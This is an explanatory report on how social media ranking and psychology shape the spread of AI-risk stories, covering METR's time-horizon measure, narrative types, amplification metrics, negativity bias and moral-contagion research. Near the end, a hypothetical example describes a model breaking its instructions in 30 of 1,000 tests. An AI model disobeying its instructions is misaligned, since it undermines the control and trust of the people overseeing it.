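# How social media platforms shape which stories about AI risk spread and last

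## What counts as a story about AI risk, and what it means for a platform to amplify it

Stories about AI risk on social media take a few recurring forms, from warnings that advanced AI could kill everyone to complaints about deepfakes and lost jobs. Platforms such as X, TikTok and Reddit hold far more posts than anyone could read, so their software chooses which posts each person sees and in what order. Users then pass some of them on, often in their own words. A claim about AI has usually gone through both steps before it reaches someone outside the field, and neither guarantees that anyone has checked it.

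Two very different posts discuss the same AI test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. In a post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors explained how people misread this number. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author did not know whether the true figure was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half, and added that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks.

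*The scariest chart in AI*, a post in the newsletter Natural 20, covers the same series of measurements, which had by then reached 14.5 hours. Its writer told readers that by mid-2026 AI agents might be able to handle tasks that take people weeks, and that AI could automate 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. "That's not science fiction," the writer added. The writer also listed criticisms of the chart, including the small number of tasks, and replied that halving the horizon would not change its growth rate.

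Someone who follows neither METR nor Natural 20 will mostly see one of these posts because another user shared it or the platform's software selected it. A post's accuracy affects whether they see it only by affecting what people share and what the software selects.

### The recurring stories

An *AI narrative* is a recurring story about what AI will do, who is responsible and what should be done. A post doesn't have to include all three parts. For example, a screenshot of METR's chart with the caption "we are not ready" leaves out who is to blame and what the remedy is, so readers have to fill these in from other posts they remember.

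*We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) divides AI narratives into four types, which later researchers have adopted. The definitions here come from *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a notice from the Hertie School, a co-author's university. In the existential-risk narrative, future systems could escape human control, with consequences up to human extinction. Effective accelerationists hold that AI should develop fast because the gains from solving global problems outweigh risks they consider minimal. Proponents of the narrative of immediate societal risks put present threats, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access, ahead of long-term dangers they regard as speculative. Proponents of the balanced narrative call for governance that deals with present and existential risks together.

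These are positions in a policy debate, and most posts don't state a position so precisely, so three plainer terms fit them better. The *extinction-risk narrative* is the story that advanced AI could escape control and kill or disempower humanity, which matches Gilardi and colleagues' category almost exactly. An *immediate-harm narrative* is a story about harm already happening, such as job loss, deepfakes, bias, copied art or harm to chatbot users. It doesn't have to rank one risk above another, so an illustrator who complains that a model copied her drawings is telling an immediate-harm story whatever she thinks about extinction. A *benefit narrative* is a story about what AI makes possible, from personal productivity to scientific discovery. Accelerationism is a strong form of it, but a video about planning meals with a chatbot also counts, though it takes no view on how fast laboratories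 should develop AI. The balanced position needs no separate term, since a post that argues for it warns of both extinction and immediate harm.

The labels work better for sorting posts than people. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three groups of people, including proponents of the existential-risk view and critics who think the most urgent risks are already here.

That works for studying what governments hear, but many writers belong to more than one group. *From paperclips to bombs* finds that discussion on LessWrong, a forum founded with an interest in long-term existential risk, moved toward tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, and the forum did not split into camps.

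Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) reached a compatible view in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, drawing on millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts, as well as 57 interviews with AI professionals. They study frames, the mental schemas through which people interpret events. In their account, Gilardi and colleagues' narratives form and dissolve within wider arguments, such as whether to slow or speed up AI development.

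Both kinds of warning also appear in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026), a study of posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. The researchers classified 146 posts under alignment, existential and agentic risks and 176 under addiction and dependency. They chose the communities for those subjects, so the similar counts are weak evidence of what Reddit users in general see.

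### Accuracy and alarm

A claim can be frightening or soothing whether or not it is true, so the table classifies claims by both tone and truth, with one AI example in each cell.

| | Calm | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, and the interval around that figure is very wide (METR) | Plaintiffs have brought several wrongful-death suits after deaths that followed conversations with chatbots (Zhu and colleagues) |
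| **Inaccurate** | Claude Opus 4.5 can work unaided for nearly five hours (a misreading that METR corrects) | AI agents could handle tasks that take people weeks by mid-2026 (Natural 20) |

Only the claim that the deaths and the lawsuits occurred belongs in the alarming and accurate cell. Whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths is a separate question, and a post that treated a filed complaint as a verdict would belong in the row below.

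The calm mistake sounds like a plain report of METR's number, but the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. A user also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since half the attempts at tasks as long as the horizon fail. Sydney Von Arx of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark the journalist Derek Thompson quotes.

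Natural 20's forecast is inconsistent with its own figures. At the 123-day doubling time the newsletter cites, a model would need about ten months to go from 14.5 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks. The 14.5-hour figure is newer than METR's January 2026 post, so those ten months end after the middle of the year.

On the pace of growth, though, the sober post partly supports the alarming one. METR's author stood by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a forecast of month-long tasks (167 working hours) in 2030, but also noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months. That is a doubling every three and a half months, slightly faster than Natural 20's 123 days. At the newsletter's rate, models would go from 14.5 hours to 167 in about 14 months. Most of METR's longer tasks lack human baselines, so the recent acceleration may be misjudged. The newsletter's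 rate may not last, but its alarming tone is no reason to dismiss the estimate.

This report therefore calls a claim *sensational* only if it is worded or selected to arouse more alarm or excitement than the evidence behind it supports. A post that gave only the top of METR's interval, "possibly more than 20 hours", would be sensational even though the number is genuine. An inflated promise of a cure is as sensational as an inflated threat.

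The extinction-risk narrative has no settled place in the table because experts dispute how likely extinction is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes broad agreement that AI presents risks but considerable disagreement about which ones. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) notes that some influential scientists and technology executives hail AI as a saviour while others call it an existential threat. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, classes lost jobs and concentrated power as observable risks and misaligned superintelligence as a speculative one.

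Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", with the idea of AI outgrowing human control still "highly contested". This is a serious criticism of the literature, but it does not show that the risk is low, since a poorly supported claim can still be true.

We cannot call the claim that AI might cause human extinction sensational in advance, but particular statements of it can be. "AI will certainly kill us all by 2030" is sensational because it expresses more confidence than anyone's evidence supports. "Some researchers think this could happen, and here is their argument" is frightening, but it may describe the dispute accurately.

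### Reach and amplification

*Reach* is the number of times a platform shows a post, usually reported as views or impressions. *Engagement* is the recorded reactions to it, such as likes, replies, shares and watch time. The *share rate* is shares divided by views, so a post with 10,000 views and 200 shares has a share rate of 2%. Share rates can be used to compare posts from small and large accounts, though imperfectly, because a ranking system may have shown one post mainly to people likely to share it.

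*Amplification* is the extra reach a post gets from a ranking system compared with a stated baseline:

amplification = (reach under ranking ÷ reach under the baseline) − 1

Suppose a platform keeps 1,000 users on a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts they follow with the newest first, and gives 4,000 users a ranked feed. A post about METR's chart reaches 60 people on the chronological feed (6%) and 360 on the ranked feed (9%). Amplification is the ratio of these percentages minus one, so here it is 9/6 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. Using the raw counts, 360 and 60, would wrongly give 500%, because the ranked group is four times as large. An amplification of 0% means equal reach, 100% means the ranked feed doubled the post's reach, and a negative figure means ranking reduced it.

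The example is a simplified version of a real experiment. When Twitter (now X) introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared that group with a sample of 4% of the other accounts. People on the chronological feed still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared, so the measured differences probably understate the effect of ranking.

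High reach does not by itself show amplification, because an account with five million followers reaches many people on any feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 1,120 X accounts that AI agents ran in November 2024. Authors with above-median followings supplied 64.5% of the posts on the chronological feed, and ranking raised that share by 3.4%, a change within the margin of error. Toxic posts made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed, and ranking raised their share by 39.2%, to roughly 5.4%. How common a kind of post is therefore doesn't show how much ranking amplifies it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that the accounts Twitter's ranking reduced most were news outlets, which often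 have huge followings.

An amplification figure is also hard to interpret without its baseline. Morosini and colleagues' ranked feed included posts from accounts the user did not follow, so their percentages measure the total difference between that feed and the comparison feed, only part of which comes from ranking. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) uses the feeds of politically balanced accounts as its baseline. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) uses the median user, so half of all users count as amplified by definition.

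Views do not show agreement either. Huszár and colleagues counted a tweet as encountered once half of it had been on the screen for half a second. By that standard, a reader who scrolls past in disgust is still counted, and may be counted several times on a platform that includes repeat views. In Morosini and colleagues' audit, ranking raised the share of right-leaning posts by 22.3% even for accounts whose agents played left-leaning users. Engagement doesn't show agreement either, because it includes angry replies. A million views of a post predicting extinction measure how often the post appeared on screens, not how many people came to believe it.

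### An older theory of public alarm

Public alarm differed from expert estimates of risk long before social media feeds existed. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. One example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which they thought unlikely to kill anyone but which led to stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power. In their framework, news of a hazard is a signal that passes through "amplification stations" such as scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each station filters the signal, adds or drops symbols and passes on a new version. People's reactions then have further effects, which spread to other companies and technologies. Signals can also weaken, a process the paper calls attenuation.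 Its examples include indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, serious risks that the public took lightly.

Kasperson and colleagues thought that open disputes among experts tend to increase public concern about a hazard people already fear. If they are right, the argument over whether AI could cause extinction may itself increase alarm, whichever side is right. They offered their ideas as a "fledgling conceptual framework", and tests came later. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which perceived risk grew as a message about a controversial topic passed along a chain of people.

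In the social amplification framework, amplification means a gap between public response and expert assessment, while in platform measurements it means a gap in reach between two feeds. A post can have either without the other. Kasperson and colleagues also denied that there is any "true" risk for the public to distort. That objection doesn't apply to the narrow meaning of "sensational", which compares a claim only with the evidence behind it.

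### From wording to lasting attention

A claim about AI passes through several stages before it reaches a stranger, and each can change how far it spreads. The first is wording. Negative claims have an advantage because of *negativity bias*, the tendency to attend to, remember and pass on bad news more than good news of equal size. *Moral-emotional language*, meaning words such as "shameful" or "betray" that carry both a moral judgement and a feeling, may also help a claim spread. The platform then ranks the post, commonly by *engagement-based ranking*, which orders each user's feed by the reactions the system predicts that user will have to each post. If people share the post, and some of those they reach share it again, the chain of shares is called a *cascade*.

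Sharers often retell a claim in their own words, and may turn METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes into "five hours" and leave out its interval. Some claims then persist while others vanish within a day. One measure of how long they last is the *discussion half-life*, the time it takes for half of a post's comments to arrive. The last stage is the effect on other concerns, which can include *crowding out*, a fall in attention to one concern caused by a rise in attention to another. If a surge of posts about METR's chart led people to post less about deaths linked to chatbots, that would be crowding out, but a rise in posts about both would not.

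## Why bad news and threats attract clicks and shares

Bad news about AI may have an advantage over good news even before a platform ranks it. Psychologists have three main explanations: missing a danger usually does more harm than missing an opportunity, people believe warnings more readily than promises, and they think better of people who give warnings. Most of the experiments concern ordinary subjects such as hair dye, urban legends and general news. In them, people often prefer negative material, but the preference is usually small, and it can change or disappear when people share a story instead of clicking on it.

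### Why people believe warnings

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, note that a listener can err by disbelieving something true or by believing something false. When a claim is about a danger, disbelieving a true one can lead to injury or death, while believing a false one usually leads to a wasted precaution. They compare the mind to a smoke detector, which is sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast because missing a fire would be much worse.

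Suppose that ignoring a true warning does 100 units of harm and taking the precaution does 1. If the warning has probability *p* of being true, ignoring it does 100*p* units of harm on average, so the precaution is worth taking whenever *p* is above 1%. It therefore makes sense to act on many warnings that are probably false. Promises have no such regular imbalance, because acting on a false promise can do either more or less harm than missing a true one.

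The instinct to heed warnings protects people from poisonous plants because avoiding a plant takes little effort. Believing a post about AI risk takes no effort either, and sharing it takes a tap. But a government deciding whether to halt AI training could face enormous losses either way, so the same instinct doesn't help it decide.

Fessler and colleagues tested whether people believe warnings more readily by writing ten facts in two versions each, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit. On a seven-point scale, 202 American volunteers gave the danger versions an average truth rating of 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. A repeat with 977 people found almost the same gap, 4.59 against 4.16. The gap was slightly larger among people who saw the world as dangerous.

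The team then looked at stories already in circulation. Coders found about three times as many hazards as benefits in 220 urban legends, and about one and a half times as many in supernatural beliefs from cultures around the world. This fits the theory, but danger also makes for a better plot, so the legends are weaker evidence than the ratings. Neither result tests the evolutionary explanation directly.

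People also tend to see those who warn them as more competent. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, showed participants pairs of nearly identical texts and asked which writer seemed more competent. In one pair, which described a computer program, one text mentioned that pressing certain keys during installation might damage the hard disk, and the other mentioned that the program took a long time to learn. About 73% of participants chose the writer who mentioned the damage, and 24% chose the other. Both remarks were negative, so a gloomy tone alone can't explain the preference. The preference disappeared for two products where the "threat" was hardly more dangerous than the alternative.

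If this carries over to AI, a commentator who mentions a danger will seem to know more than one who only describes what a model can do. Readers would be responding to the mention of danger rather than the evidence for it, so careless warnings would benefit as well as careful ones.

### Passing a threat along

Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer used a version of the children's game of telephone to test whether people repeat warnings, which is a separate question from whether they believe them. According to ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, volunteers read a paragraph about a product such as running shoes or acne medication, containing two threats, two other negative statements and four neutral ones. A group of 25 people chose the seven sentences most worth passing on, the next 25 chose six of those, and so on for five rounds.

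Threats survived best, even when the text called the danger rare or put its probability at 2%. When the researchers asked what people wanted to hear more about, unlikely threats drew 63%, against 38% for other negative statements and 34% for very likely good news. Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* stresses that this effect is narrower than a general negativity bias, because people preferred an improbable threat to a more probable annoyance.

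If people share threats almost regardless of how likely they are, a writer who adds "but this is unlikely" to a story about extinction risk from AI is being honest but may do little to slow its spread.

Blaine and Boyer's volunteers had to pass something on, though, while social media users can choose to share nothing. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compared the two situations using the same stories. In one experiment, 1,080 British participants formed chains of three and rewrote a story as if retelling it to a friend. In the other, 1,200 people said whether they would share a story, without actually sharing it, and they declined more than 70% of the time. Threats helped a story survive retelling but made no detectable difference to sharing, whether with friends or anonymously. Negative content without a particular threat helped in both experiments.

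*Individual choose-to-transmit decisions* (2018) goes further against the threat theory. In two of its studies, Americans more often chose to pass on calm, positive stories than alarming ones about threats and social interactions. Threats therefore seem to have a more reliable advantage when people retell a story than when they press a share button, which requires much less memory.

### One negative word in a headline

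The evidence on clicks is much better, thanks to Upworthy, a website that became famous in the 2010s for headlines designed to make people curious. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising ones on randomly chosen visitors and recorded who clicked. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so differences in clicks come from the presentation, not the news.

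For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained 22,743 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. They committed to an analysis plan before seeing the data. Removing tests with only one version of the headline left 12,448 tests, with 53,699 headlines and 205 million impressions. The average click rate was 1.39%.

Software used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word raises a click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

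The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", none of which names a threat. The researchers counted words for particular emotions. As they had predicted, sad words raised clicks and joyful words lowered them. Fearful words also lowered clicks, which the researchers had not predicted, and the result for anger was inconclusive. These effects were all under 1% for a typical (one standard deviation) change in how many such words a headline used. Moral words also lowered clicks, although other research links them to sharing.

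Fearful headlines drew fewer clicks in the Upworthy data, though some people cite it as proof that fear sells. If the pattern holds for AI, a headline about a family's loss after a chatbot conversation would get slightly more clicks than one about terrifying machines.

An accurate headline about METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5 might read, "New test finds AI model completes half of software tasks that take people five hours." If a site showed this headline 100,000 times at Upworthy's average click rate, it would get 1,390 clicks. Changing "New" to "Troubling", which the dictionary counts as negative, would raise that to about 1,422. The 32 extra clicks are fewer than the 37 or so by which chance alone typically moves a count of this size.

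An editor could not detect the effect of one added negative word in a single headline test. Detecting it reliably would take roughly two million views of each version, while the average Upworthy test had about 16,500 views in total. But over 1,000 headlines, each shown 100,000 times, the added word would bring about 32,000 extra clicks, while chance variation would be only about 1,200 clicks. A publisher that always keeps the winning headline will therefore drift slightly towards negative wording over time, even if nobody there intends it.

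Still, the number of negative words explains little of why one headline beats another. For a story about a rape at work, Upworthy's editors tested one headline that named the crime and another that asked people who support the troops for 12 minutes of their time. The first had a click rate of 0.92% and the second 0.21%. Negative words, at 2.3% each, could not produce a more than fourfold difference.

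An article's position and displayed like count also matter far more. In the experiment in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), moving an article from the bottom of a list to the top raised its predicted chance of a click by 141% to 162%. Displaying the highest like count instead of the lowest raised it by 158% to 268%.

### Does the Upworthy result hold up?

Matias (2024), who helped assemble the archive, reported that 22% of the tests may not have been properly randomized. Upworthy's site probably had a caching problem from June 2013 to January 2014 that made it show everyone the same headline for a while, then switch to the next. Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. So did a second team, which had compared 24,333 pairs of similar headlines and also found that negative-emotion words raised clicks.

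Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) tested the findings more thoroughly in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*. They reproduced both original claims, first from the published description and then with the original code. Then they replaced the dictionary with two large language models that judged the meaning of a whole headline. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive ones no longer drew fewer. The drop in clicks may therefore come from particular words, such as "beautiful" and "love", rather than from good news itself. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2025) replied in *Response to Replication Report*, emphasising that their main finding, on negative language, had survived every test.

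It is harder to know how well clicks on Upworthy predict what happens on a feed. Upworthy's tests showed each headline to a random share of visitors, whereas a ranking system changes who sees a post as reactions arrive. A small early lead could grow on a feed, or disappear if the system gives more weight to something else. Upworthy also called itself a positive news outlet, and its click rates fell over time, perhaps because readers tired of the style. The experiment is strong evidence about which headline people open when all else is equal, which is rarely the case on a feed.

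### Sharing is a different decision

Robertson and colleagues point out that sharing, unlike clicking, is public. People consider their reputation and their group when they share, so fear and anger might matter more for sharing than for clicking. Nobody has an Upworthy-style archive of sharing experiments, so the evidence comes from studies that observe what people share without controlling what they see.

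*News source bias and sentiment on social media* (Knutson, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studied 29.9 million Twitter posts by 182 American news organisations from 2011 to 2020. Software scored how positive and how negative the words in each post were. About 47% of posts had negative content and 26% had positive content. The researchers ranked each post by its number of reposts against other posts from the same outlet in the same year, so that famous outlets would not dominate the results.

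Strongly negative posts, such as a report of an intruder shot dead with his own gun, made up about 21% of the total. Politically biased outlets published more of these posts than balanced outlets did and got more reposts from them. Over the decade, the link between strongly negative wording and reposts grew stronger, especially for balanced outlets. In Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024), Brian Knutson said such posts spread among balanced outlets because those outlets followed biased ones in pursuit of engagement.

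This is a correlation, and people may have reposted news of the shooting because of the event itself rather than the negative tone of the posts. The bar for scoring a story as negative was also low. A report that the US drug regulator was planning stricter vaccine guidelines counted as mildly negative, and by that standard most news about AI regulation would too.

The effect is larger for links to news articles. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) studied 95,282 articles from four British and American newspapers. After adjusting for other features of the articles, they found that Facebook and Twitter users posted links to negative articles 91% more often. The gap was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter. Once someone had tweeted a link, negative articles gained only about 2% more retweets, so most of their advantage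 came from people's choices about which articles to post.

But Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) found almost the reverse in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, which analysed 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no overall difference in shares.

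Part of the conflict is about what counts as negative. Talaga and colleagues trained a language model to classify posts, and it labelled 12.6% of a typical outlet's posts as negative, far below the 47% in the Stanford data. The teams also measured different behaviour. Watson and colleagues counted readers who posted a link, while Talaga and colleagues counted reactions to a newspaper's own post, and many readers may be reluctant to "like" bad news. A story about a deepfake scandal could get fewer reactions on a newspaper's Facebook page and still appear in more people's posts. Neither dataset separates out AI stories, so I would not trust either to settle what happens to them.

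### More shares, fewer views

Whether negative posts appear to do better than neutral ones can depend on the measure used. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts that X users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. After adjustment for topic, number of followers and other features, negative posts had 26.5% more reposts and 12.0% more likes than neutral ones, but 9.7% fewer impressions.

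Suppose a neutral post gets 10,000 impressions and 100 reposts, a share rate of 1%. A comparable negative post would get about 9,030 impressions and 126 reposts, a share rate of 1.4%. Whether negativity seems to help or hinder the post's spread therefore depends on whether someone counts reposts or views.

This is odd, because each repost should bring new views. X's ranking may have shown negative posts to fewer strangers, or the posts may have circulated among followers who were already keen to repost them. The data don't show which explanation is right or, since every post in the sample was misleading, whether accurate posts follow the same pattern. Still, an alarming claim about AI with thousands of reposts may have reached fewer people than its repost count suggests.

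Good news can spread too. Positive misleading posts in the same data had about 14% more reposts than neutral ones. Watson and colleagues note that an earlier study of *New York Times* articles, by Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman, found that positive articles were more likely to make the paper's "most emailed" list. Berger and Milkman also found that awe and amusement encourage people to share. A story about AI contributing to a scientific discovery can inspire awe, and a video of a chatbot's silly mistake can amuse people. Writers who want attention therefore have a reason to exaggerate AI's promise as well as its dangers.

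### Harms with and without a victim

Most of this research counts words or sorts stories into positive and negative. Whether a story has a person in it also matters, and researchers have tested this with short stories about AI harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. In the United States, Britain and Australia, 1,794 people rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

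In the experiment, every kind of story raised readers' concern, but stories about one victim raised it more than other accounts of the same risk. Readers found those stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. The experiment measured concern, not clicks or shares, so it doesn't show that such stories spread further.

This gives the immediate-harm narrative an advantage. A writer on chatbot harms can describe someone who died, and a writer on deepfakes can describe someone whose face appeared in one. Nobody has died in an AI takeover, so writers on extinction risk have to rely on probabilities, arguments, or very large numbers of future deaths, the kind of material that moved readers less.

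Writers can make a threat from AI more compelling by inventing a victim. The most compelling story in the experiment was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only story set in a hypothetical future rather than based on news reports. A fictional death can help readers understand how a danger would work, but it is not evidence that the danger is likely. Blaine and Boyer's results suggest that many readers would share the story anyway.

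Stories about real victims can mislead too, because one death after a conversation with a chatbot doesn't show how often such deaths happen. Readers need statistics to know that, but the statistical version was less affecting in the experiment.

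## How moral and emotional wording spreads posts

Moral words slightly lowered clicks on Upworthy's headlines, but people share things for different reasons than they click on them. On Twitter, posts usually get more retweets when they contain moral-emotional language, an effect psychologists call moral contagion. Later work estimated a smaller effect than the first study did and showed that it varies a lot by topic. Almost all of this research concerns politics, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

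### Counting the words

The usual method starts with two lists, one of words about right and wrong and one of words about feelings. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) compared two such lists in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* and found 329 words only on the moral list, such as "duty", 819 only on the emotional list, such as "fear", and 159 on both, such as "hate". Software then counts how many of these 159 moral-emotional words each post contains. As a check, the team showed 50 people a set of words from each group and asked which set best combined morality and emotion. The moral-emotional set received 76% of the votes.

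The software scores individual words regardless of how a sentence uses them. *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) includes "war" among its examples from the research, so a post about a price war between AI companies would score a point. "They knew, and they released it anyway" would probably score nothing, though it is an accusation. "I fear where AI is heading" also scores nothing, because "fear" is only on the emotional list.

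### Why such words might spread

In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel attribute the spread of moral-emotional posts to motivation, attention and design. People share these posts partly to show which side they are on. The words also stand out in a crowded feed, and likes and ranking systems reward posts that get a reaction.

Outrage also gives readers more ways to respond. They may have little to add to a report that a company's model failed a test, but if a post says the company should be ashamed, they can agree, join the criticism or object, all of which count as engagement. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of news on YouTube in South Korea and the United States, cites earlier evidence that people feel stronger outrage at immoral acts they encounter online than at those they encounter offline.

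Brady and Van Bavel (2025) tested the loyalty explanation in experiments with supporters of political parties. Strong partisans were more willing to share moral-emotional messages, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly they felt about the issue. Sharing these messages made people look more committed to their own party, but also less open-minded and less worth talking to across party lines. Briefly reminding people of their party identity had mixed effects on sharing, which is a problem for the loyalty explanation because such reminders should make people more eager to show their loyalty.

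### The first measurements

For the 2017 study, Brady and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They estimated how the number of retweets changed with each extra word of a given kind, after adjusting for the author's followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video.

Words that were both moral and emotional were associated with a larger increase in retweets than words that were only one or the other. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% more for same-sex marriage and 24% more for climate change, or about 20% more on average. Purely moral words were associated with 4% more retweets for climate change, but made no detectable difference for gun control or same-sex marriage. Purely emotional words were associated with 15%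 more for same-sex marriage, 8% more for climate change and no more for gun control.

Negativity bias doesn't fully explain this pattern. In the climate tweets, each negative moral-emotional word went with 31% more retweets, while positive ones made no clear difference. In the same-sex marriage tweets, each positive word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Most of that conversation was celebratory at the time, and people passed on what suited the mood.

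Sad words were associated with fewer retweets on all three topics, about 27% fewer on average. On Upworthy, sad words had raised clicks. If both results hold for AI, a story about a family grieving a death that followed a chatbot conversation could attract many readers but few shares, while an angry post about the same death could be shared more.

Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, and counted retweets from the poster's own side separately. Moral-emotional language spread about 20% better within a side than across sides for gun control and 34% better for climate change. The difference for same-sex marriage was inconclusive. An angry post can therefore get many retweets and still reach few people who disagree with it.

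### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data and then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on COVID-19, the #MeToo movement, the Mueller report, the Women's March, the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two of these, COVID-19 and the Mueller report. When the researchers added the original study's adjustments, the COVID-19 effect fell from 15% per word to an undetectable 1%, while the Mueller effect held at 27%.

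The researchers then ran a deliberately silly test, counting how many times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters got more retweets in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words did.

Tweet length could plausibly explain the link between the letter Z and sharing, since longer tweets contain more of every letter and may also contain more worth sharing. Longer tweets also contain more moral-emotional words, so length could inflate the original finding in the same way.

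More broadly, Burton and colleagues argue that researchers have to make many arbitrary choices when they analyze data like these. The typical tweet gets no retweets and a rare one gets 100,000, so researchers must decide whether to keep the rare ones. They must also choose which features of posts and authors to adjust for. When Burton and colleagues ran every combination of choices they considered defensible, some gave a positive effect for moral-emotional words, some a negative one and some none.

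One answer to that complaint is to fix the choices in advance. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, registered their analysis plan before testing 849,266 posts, and found 15% more shares per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies covering 4.8 million posts. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the pooled increase as 13% per word, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 20%. The original estimate of 20% is at the top of that interval. A Northwestern University summary of the paper lists the pooled increase as 12%.

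Two of the new paper's four authors had worked on the original study, though the registered plan limits how much that could matter. The bigger limitation is that pooling correlations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't rule out a hidden cause like the one that made the letter Z look contagious. Brady and Van Bavel's experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because the wording changed what people said they would share, although saying so in an experiment is not the same as posting.

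*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead of word lists to rate the moral content of tweets in nine collections, the three from 2017 and Burton's six. Moral content was associated with more retweets in seven of them, and the multipliers were often two to three times as large as those from word lists. The work is unfinished, and the comparison is not like for like, because the word-list figures it gives for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change match the 2017 results for purely moral words, which had little or no effect. The language model also matched people's judgments of whether a tweet was moral only slightly more often than the word lists did (72% against 68% to 70%), which makes such a large jump in the estimates hard to trust.

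### One finding, two wordings

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests on a new model, and in 30 of them the model does something its instructions forbid. Here are two ways to post about it.

Sober: "In 1,000 tests, the new model broke its instructions 30 times."

Accusatory: "Shame on this evil company. Its new model broke its instructions 30 times in 1,000 tests, and regulators should punish it."

The accusatory post has three moral-emotional words, "shame", "evil" and "punish", and the sober version has none. The statistical model behind these studies multiplies expected shares by 1 + *b* for each extra word, so three extra words multiply them by (1 + *b*)³. With the original estimate of *b*, 0.20, the accusatory post should get 1.73 times as many shares as the sober version. With the pooled estimate, 0.13, it should get 1.44 times as many.

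| Estimate | *b* | (1 + *b*)³ | Predicted shares if the sober post gets 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2017 | 0.20 | 1.73 | 173 |
| Preregistered replication | 0.15 | 1.52 | 152 |
| Pooled, 27 studies | 0.13 | 1.44 | 144 |
| Bottom of the pooled interval | 0.06 | 1.19 | 119 |

The studies compare different posts by different people, so the last column doesn't predict what would happen if one writer changed their wording. Writers who call companies evil may be reacting to worse events, or may have followers who like that kind of language, and a careful researcher who started using the word wouldn't gain those followers.

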